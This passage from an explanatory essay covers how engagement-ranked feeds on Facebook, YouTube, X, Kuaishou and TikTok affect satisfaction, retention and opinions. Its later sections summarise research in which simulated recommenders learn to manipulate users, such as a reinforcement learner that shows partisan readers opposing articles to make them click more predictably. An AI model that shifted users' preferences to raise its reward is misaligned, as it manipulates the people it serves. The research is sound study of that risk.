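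Moreishness isn't always harmful, since gripping videos are often good ones. Suppose the average value of a video is 2 + *p* instead of 2. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to 6.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55. After that it declines, reaching zero when the average session is 14.5 videos long.

The model shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It assumes that users can predict what a visit will be worth, and that only the reflective self's judgement counts. Some people would dispute the second assumption, because a person who enjoys an evening of silly videos and calls it a waste the next morning may be wrong to call it a waste.

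### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's engagement ranking showed users with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a site for paid online tasks. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated these tweets, about 20 in total, in random order. Because everyone rated both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results.

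The table shows the average difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| What users reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
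| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets, but users would prefer it to only about 52% of them. According to users, the ranking barely improved their feeds overall and made the political part worse.

Yet people use the ranked feed much more. In a long-running Twitter experiment, users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because ratings of single tweets may miss qualities of the whole feed, such as variety. Still, the results suggest that ranking can greatly increase use without showing people much more of what they say they want.

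Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about 20. These tweets were happier, less angry and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, so ranking by stated preference could make people's feeds more one-sided.

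Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which left many tweets tied. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility without showing users more content from their own side.

The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced the algorithm they rated.

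### YouTube moves from views to ratings

YouTube began using watch time to rank suggested videos in March 2012 and search results in October. The company reported that total viewing time rose immediately. This confirms that the new objective worked as designed, but because viewing time was the target, the increase isn't independent evidence that viewers were happier. YouTube acknowledged at the time that more viewing also gave its partners more opportunities to earn revenue.

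By 2021 YouTube no longer treated all viewing as equally good. In the company's explainer, an engineer admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube measures "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. If someone watches an hour of gossip and gives it two stars, then watches a ten-minute tutorial and gives it five, their watch time is 70 minutes and their valued watchtime is 10 minutes.

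YouTube doesn't rely on ratings alone either, because someone may be very satisfied with a video that the company doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, human evaluators judge whether videos are authoritative or borderline, and models extend their judgements to the rest of the catalogue.

### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts higher if it expected people to discuss them with friends. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) described these as posts that prompt "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on the site but get more value from it.

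Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to describe what happened inside the company. Facebook had a second motive, because comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017. It measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
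| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before these adjustments, a holiday photo with 100 likes scored 100 points, while a post with 20 likes and 20 long, angry comments scored 620.

The change achieved some of its aims. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. People also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful.

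However, publishers and political parties learned to write posts that earned more points. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. BuzzFeed had reason to complain because it had lost traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

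The evidence on users' satisfaction is mixed. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with a group that kept the old one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

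These results can be reconciled. Surveys repeated over time reflect everything that changes, while the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking a user is given. The comparison misses how the new ranking changed what publishers wrote, because people on the old ranking saw those posts too. The new ranking could therefore have been slightly better for each user, given the posts available, while making those posts worse for everyone.

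Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for civic and health posts in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other posts "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI (meaningful social interactions) was a points score that Facebook had introduced to measure meaningful contact, and the company was now protecting the score for its own sake.

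Facebook defended the change. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal Facebook memo, argues that research on well-being drove the change and that one platform's ranking can't explain political divisions that began decades earlier. That may be true of the divisions, but it doesn't address the finding that the points rewarded outrage. In 2021 Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

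### Turning a few answers into a training signal

Surveys can distinguish a furious comment from a friendly one, but few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of viewers respond. A million views therefore produce a million watch times but fewer than 100 questionnaire answers.

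The usual solution, which YouTube uses for its star ratings, is to have a model predict the missing survey answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google and Google DeepMind did this for a large commercial recommender. They first checked whether surveys gave them information that behaviour didn't. In more than two million rated interactions, people who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but people who had finished the same fraction often gave very different ratings.

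They then added a small satisfaction network to a REINFORCE recommender like the one Chen and colleagues built for YouTube. The recommender learns embeddings of users and items from the plentiful engagement data, and the small network uses these embeddings to predict satisfaction ratings. The researchers prevent the small network's errors from changing the embeddings. For every past recommendation, the reward combines the engagement that followed with the predicted rating. If the reward were minutes watched multiplied by a predicted rating from 0 to 1, two ten-minute views with predicted ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 would receive rewards of 9 and 3.

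In live tests, the new reward produced more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones than a reward based on engagement. Likes rose and dislikes fell, although neither was part of the new reward. This is supporting evidence because likes and dislikes come from a different source than the surveys.

Kuaishou wanted its ranking model to learn continuously from new survey answers. It asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them reply satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. It trains a separate set of parameters to score satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, using the same pairwise loss as a search engine. This separation keeps the much larger volume of watch data from outweighing the answers.

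A further loss, adapted from a method for training language models called direct preference optimisation, passes the result to the main model. Let *m* be the main model's score for a video and *s* the survey network's score, with + marking the satisfying video of a pair and − the unsatisfying one:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(*m*₊/*s*₊) − log(*m*₋/*s*₋)])

σ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. Suppose the survey network gives the two videos 0.6 and 0.3, while the main model gives both 0.5. The loss is 0.728. If the main model changes its scores to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.693. Training therefore moves the main model towards favouring the satisfying video. The app uses only the main model's score to rank videos for a viewer.

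Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, so Kuaishou didn't have to choose between them. This may be because its survey measures something close to engagement. Li and colleagues validated the questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual with the same videos, but a questionnaire that merely duplicated engagement would show the same pattern.

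### Who answers the surveys?

People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. Suppose enthusiasts and casual viewers each account for 10,000 video views. Enthusiasts answer a survey after 4% of their views and give an average of 4.5 stars, while casual viewers answer after 1% and give an average of 3. The 500 answers average 4.2 stars, although the true average across all views is 3.75.

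*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which is also used for position bias. A model estimates how likely each viewer is to respond, and answers from less likely responders count for more. In the example, an enthusiast's answer counts as 25 and a casual viewer's as 100, which gives the correct average of 3.75. The correction works only for differences that the model can detect. If two viewers look identical in the data but only the angry one replies, no weight based on that data will fix the error.

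*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomly assigning users to an A/B test doesn't solve the problem either, because a change to the system can also affect who responds. If a new ranking drives dissatisfied people out of the app before they see the survey, the average satisfaction score goes up. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so it also misses many people who disliked the video enough to skip it at once.

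Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post makes *you* angry can give a very different result from asking whether it would make *people* angry. The staff also found it hard to get answers below four on a five-point scale. To spread the answers out, YouTube once used a scale with "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

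Users' answers to even a well-designed survey are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still help when a system applies them to billions of views. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Specific questions seem to work especially well. *USM* (2024) used surveys about bad experiences, with a correction for who responds, and reduced reports of sexual or inappropriate content by 1.44% to 3.9%.

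### Do satisfied users come back?

Platforms can argue that people who regret their visits will eventually stop coming, so a company that wants to keep its users has to give them something they value. An employee in a Facebook training video said that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this argument. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits carry information about what the user values that session length does not.

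In two long experiments, ranking changes had opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term. Facebook removed several quality measures, mainly its penalties for clickbait and for pages crammed with advertisements, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's after three months. Both examples come from Cunningham and colleagues' summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

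Many participants had found that higher predicted engagement goes with lower quality, especially for political and health content. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. YouTube, however, says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average on its own service.

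Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Workshop participants described similar experiments, lasting months or years, in which retention fell. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used quality measures, so engagement predictions can't account for the whole difference.

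There is less evidence that satisfaction itself improves retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Kuaishou's gain of 0.04% has since provided some, although it is tiny and covers only a week. The workshop summary also credits YouTube's move to watch time with a long-term rise in retention, but the YouTube explainer it cites reports only the initial fall in views.

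Retention also doesn't measure how much users gain from each visit. In the worked example above, the user keeps visiting whether a visit is worth 5 points or 1. Real users have different alternatives, so some would leave sooner than others as the value of a visit fell, but those who stayed could still be getting much less than before. Users may also come back because their friends are there. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier, so returning to an app doesn't prove that it improves people's lives.

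Broad measures of happiness can't settle whether engagement measures what users value. Even large changes to ranking usually move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and most experiments are too small to detect a benefit or harm of that size.

Companies also decide on most changes long before their slow effects appear. Launch tests typically last one or two weeks, while comparisons with a group kept on the old system last six to twelve months. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos still looked like a mistake after three weeks, and Facebook's removal of its quality measures still looked like an improvement after a month. Most platforms therefore give quality its own weight in the ranking, even when that reduces engagement in the short run.

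## Do rankings change what people want or believe?

A system that maximises clicks could learn what people already like, or it could change people so that they are easier to please. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms change people. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote Russell's description of an algorithm that learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward. Russell expects the algorithm to make users more predictable, and adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably.

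A recommender gets more clicks from predictable viewers because it has to pick videos without data on what they want that evening. A viewer who wants cooking videos on a random half of evenings and football on the rest will click on a single suggestion about half the time, while one who always wants football will click on football every time. If showing the first viewer football videos could make them always want football, their clicks would double.

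For Russell's claim to hold, recommendations must be able to change what people want, training must reward such changes, a deployed system must have learned to produce them, and the effect must be large. Most of the technical research is about whether training rewards such changes, and it relies on simulated users. The evidence from real people is mainly about whether recommendations influence them at all, and how much.

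### When does training reward changing the user?

Training a click model on a fixed log doesn't reward it for changing people, because adjusting the model can't alter past clicks. But once the model is in use, its rankings affect which clicks are recorded, so it can influence its later training data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this influence in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The data may shift because people's tastes change or because some people leave. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles can end up with more extreme readers simply because moderate ones stop visiting.

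A system can have an incentive without acting on it. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's results. It is *hidden* if the learning method would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited data and computing power, and *revealed* if it would. Most recommenders probably have an incentive to make users more predictable, so whether they learn to do so depends largely on the learning method.

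Krueger and colleagues built very small tests to find out which methods do. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The second number has a variance of 1, so a guess of *g* has an expected squared error of

1 + *g*²

Guessing 0.51 adds 0.26 to the error in this round but removes the first number's variance from the error in the next. If that variance is more than 0.26, a program that minimised total error over both rounds would guess 0.51.

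Programs almost never learned this trick through ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues also tried *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the manipulative guess. The loss was the same, but the selection step favoured programs that had benefited from their own earlier influence.

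Training a system to ignore future rewards doesn't always work either. In another test, a program can give up half a point now to raise its next reward by one point. With a discount of zero, which makes only immediate rewards count, it should learn never to do this. Yet in three of five runs, a program trained this way with a common reinforcement learning method made the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time. The program tended to repeat its choices, so a sacrifice usually followed an earlier one and coincided with the higher reward the earlier one had earned. The method wrongly attributed that reward to the current sacrifice.

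Companies that keep the winners of A/B tests also select systems by their later results, whatever loss the systems were trained to minimise. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this process, but it resembles population-based training closely enough to make their findings relevant. It probably selects only weakly for systems that change users' tastes slowly, because launch tests are short.

Their last experiment simulates a news site where showing readers an article always increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like the top article come back more often. Recommenders that went through population-based training became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation's rules guarantee that readers' interests change, so the experiment shows only that the choice of learning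 method affects how much they change.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own influence. This largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### A recommender that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulate a political news feed in which the system can get more reward by changing readers' preferences. They compare what a system learned to recommend with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on readers' later preferences. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence on readers, and the researchers call this *user tampering*.

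The feed recommends 30 articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The five simulated readers range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises readers' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views increased polarisation among real social media users.

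Suppose each right-wing article shown multiplies the strong-left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.05. Showing 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles shown first get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 56%. The 23 left-wing articles that follow then get 12.9 clicks, for a total of 13.6.

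The reinforcement learning system learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what they liked and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, then switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It could not shift the centrist's preferences this way, and recommended what that reader already liked. It used the same strategies on partisan readers who were not part of its training.

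A much cruder policy earned about as many clicks. It recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced manipulative policies when an almost harmless alternative was available. But the result also suggests that manipulation earned the system few extra clicks, even in a simulation whose rules made it possible.

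### Estimating a preference shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, whose team includes Russell, look for a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users. In their simulation, users' tastes and items are embeddings, and the dot product of the two gives an item's value to the user. The chance that the user picks an item grows with that value:

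P(choose *x*) ∝ e^(β × value of *x*)

A larger β makes the user's choices more predictable. If an item worth 1 and an item worth 0 are shown equally often, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

Tastes in this simulation lie on a circle, and all users start near 130°. Users with tastes near 270° are the most predictable (β = 4), and there is a smaller peak in predictability at 80° (β = 1). Following an economic model, users are assumed to gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore get more engagement by moving users' tastes far from where they started.

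Carroll and colleagues use three standards to judge the items that users chose: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Short-sighted recommender | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
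| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained with reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value to users when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalised version, which was also rewarded for the other two measures during training, kept users much closer to their original tastes but got 30% less engagement than reinforcement learning.

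A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from what simulated users saw and chose. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. It estimated a total of 8.91 across the three measures for unpenalised reinforcement learning, when the true total was 6.33.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real platforms may not reward it. The comparison with random recommendations is also debatable, because someone who comes to love jazz after a good recommender introduces them to it would count as having drifted from their "natural" tastes. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

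### Have deployed systems learned to do this?

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The designs companies have published make a long campaign to change users unlikely. In the example of the strong-left reader, a discount of 0.9 per article would make the manipulative plan worth 3.0 clicks, compared with 3.8 for showing left-wing articles throughout. Pinterest's RecoMind discounts later rewards even more steeply, and YouTube's REINFORCE recommender counts rewards only from the next 4 to 10 hours. Changing someone's political views probably takes longer. Systems that reward return visits, like Kuaishou's, leave more room for slow influence.

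A ranking can still change what people want or believe when training does not reward such changes. For example, a model trained only to make better predictions may strengthen an interest by repeatedly showing people more of what they clicked on. The rest of the evidence therefore concerns any influence, whether or not a system learned to exert it.

### Following, strengthening or creating a taste

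Suppose dieting videos rise from 5% to 40% of a teenager's viewing over a month. If the teenager wanted that many from the start and the system took a month to detect it, the system *followed* a taste. If a mild interest grew because the videos kept appearing, the system *strengthened* it. If the teenager had no interest in dieting before the feed introduced it, the system *created* the taste.

A viewing log could look the same whether a feed revealed an existing taste or helped to create one. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what similar people come to want when they have a different feed, and whether the interest lasts once the feed changes. In the Chinese bedtime experiment, for example, higher viewing alone can't show which of these the celebrity clips did.

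### What YouTube recommends to partisan viewers

Early research mostly concluded that YouTube's recommender led people to extremist videos. *Systematic review*, published in 2022, found seven studies of the question, six of which implicated the recommender. But finding a path of recommendations from mainstream to extremist videos doesn't show that people follow it, or that they would have watched something milder without it.

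Researchers can measure where recommendations lead by using *sock puppets*, automated accounts that pose as viewers. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* rates videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). Recommendations to very left-wing and very right-wing sock puppets were heavily one-sided from the start and became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed one after another. The average rating moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the right-wing ones.

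*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations with what real people watched, using the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of American desktop users. Of the 125, 93 watched a lot of far-right videos and 32 watched mostly centrist ones. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations instead, with one picking the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

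The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the real person. After adjusting for what each person had watched before, the estimated difference was 0.029 for bots that followed the top sidebar video, 0.016 for those that followed a random sidebar video and 0.047 for those that followed a random homepage video. For comparison, the standard deviation of partisanship across videos was 0.08. The difference was larger for people who watched more far-right videos and small for centrists. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

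The team also tested how long a user's old viewing habits affect YouTube's recommendations. Bots first copied the viewing histories of 44 far-right viewers, then switched to those of centrist viewers. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was steadily pushing far-right viewers toward more extreme videos than they would choose themselves. But the test is easy to pass, because almost any mix of popular videos would be more moderate than what a heavy far-right viewer chooses. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped those choices, so they may not reflect only the viewer's own preferences. The method also can't measure persuasion, because bots have no opinions to change.

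The experiments date from early 2023, after YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, so they can't show whether the older system radicalised people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their data excluded viewing on phones.

A 2023 study by Annie Chen and colleagues, which combined a survey of 1,181 Americans with their browsing records, had similar results. According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the study found that few people watched extremist channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them and to hold more hostile attitudes towards women. This suggests that YouTube's recommendations mostly reflected existing tastes. It doesn't show where those tastes came from, because a recommendation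 could have led people to subscribe in the first place.

### Testing whether slanted recommendations persuade people

Liu and colleagues measured opinions directly in four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using a site they built to look like YouTube. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later they watched a starting video and chose what to watch next from four recommendations at a time. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched. The other group got two from each side. After five videos, participants answered questions about their opinions, their feelings towards the other party and their trust in the media.

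The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more and more extreme or stayed at the same level. It also found no substantial effect.

The starting video did affect people with moderate views, so videos can persuade even though the recommendations showed no effect. The two sets of recommendations may have been too similar to produce a difference. Someone who clicked at random four times would watch an average of 2.5 videos from the starting video's side with the slanted recommendations and 2 with the balanced ones. Real viewers don't click at random, but the difference in what they saw could still be small.

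The design does have an advantage over audits of the current YouTube, because Liu and colleagues could make the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. Their results give some indication of what a more partisan recommender would do in a single session.

### Changing the feeds of real users

Experiments on social networks have lasted longer and given conflicting results. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, measured the political effects of the three-month test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In 2023 they reported in *Science* that users with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, these users also saw less uncivil content. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political knowledge or polarisation on either platform.

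Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, found that a more targeted change did affect people. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days with a browser extension, without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension showed people either more or fewer of them. People shown more of these posts felt colder towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those shown fewer felt warmer by about the same amount. This is strong evidence that ranking can influence attitudes, but the researchers chose what to promote, so the experiment doesn't show what an engagement-based ranking would do.

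Another experiment on X, published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, compared the company's algorithm with a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

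This asymmetry makes the Facebook and Instagram result harder to interpret. Those users had already spent years with an algorithmic feed, so turning it off for three months might not have undone any effects it had. But the platforms differ in their users and algorithms, so the X result doesn't prove that Facebook's feed had changed anyone's views.

The X experiment shows a change in opinion, but it doesn't support Russell's explanation of how such changes arise. An algorithm that promotes conservative posts because they get more engagement can persuade some readers even if it hasn't learned that conservative readers are easier to predict.

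### What short experiments can miss

An effect too small to detect in one session could build up over years. If each session moved someone's opinion by 0.002 standard deviations and the changes added up, 250 sessions would move it by half a standard deviation. The changes might instead fade between sessions, or other influences might cancel them out. A half-hour experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

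Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. An experiment that divides 9,000 people into two equal groups has a standard error of

√(1/4,500 + 1/4,500) = 0.021 standard deviations

The experiment would miss an average shift of 0.04 standard deviations about half the time. If one person in 100 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average shift would be only 0.01, and the experiment would almost certainly miss it. On a platform with a billion users, one in 100 is ten million people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

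Experiments that randomly assign individuals to different rankings also miss effects that reach both groups, such as any change in opinion caused by the angrier posts that followed Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act on the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission argues that these "rabbit holes" can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially if the viewers are minors or vulnerable adults.

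Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes more of the Commission's reasoning. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. This argument is about repetition, and it holds even if the videos don't become more extreme and the algorithm hasn't learned to change anyone. Any model that treats watching as interest could produce this loop. The harm could come from recommending too much of what someone already likes, as well as from strengthening that interest.

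The Commission believes that TikTok did not properly assess the risks of its recommender, which Article 34 of the act requires, or take effective measures to reduce them, which Article 35 requires (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the Commission used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they were concerned with the effect of seeing hundreds of similar ones. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed don't work, because refreshing it helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

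Officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to assess. The published summary gives no estimate of how much the feed worsens anyone's mental health. A teenager who is already unhappy may watch more sad videos, so a link between sad videos and unhappiness would not by itself show that the videos caused it.

TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that when the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it left out about 10% of its users as a control group. If TikTok measured users' wellbeing, comparing the two groups could show whether repeated exposure does harm.

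TikTok rejects the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). It can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. The KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

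## In what sense does a ranking system have a goal?

In Russell's account, a social media algorithm changes its users in order to get more clicks, which implies that the algorithm has a goal. A system could also change people as a side effect, without anything in it selecting recommendations to change them, and that would need a different remedy.

### Being optimised and optimising

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Under its definition, a system is an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Similarly, training adjusts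 an image classifier's parameters until it makes few errors, but the finished network generally doesn't search for anything.

Good results don't show that a system is an optimiser, because any behaviour maximises some objective, even if that objective is only to behave in exactly that way. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it isn't an optimiser.

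The click model in a ranking system is much like the image classifier in that it doesn't search. The program that sorts the model's outputs does, because it compares a few hundred candidates by an explicit score and puts the highest first. By this definition the whole system is an optimiser, but a very limited one, because it searches a list of videos rather than a set of plans. Its objective is the ranking score rather than clicks, so if the model overrates a video enough to give it the highest score, the program puts it first even if nobody clicks on it.

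Engineers wrote that search deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a network that runs its own search, possibly for a different objective. Suppose a program learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the red objects. In their published papers on recommenders, companies report no learned search of this kind, but their engineers weren't looking for one.

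### What counts as an agent?

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. The main proposed definitions differ in the evidence they require.

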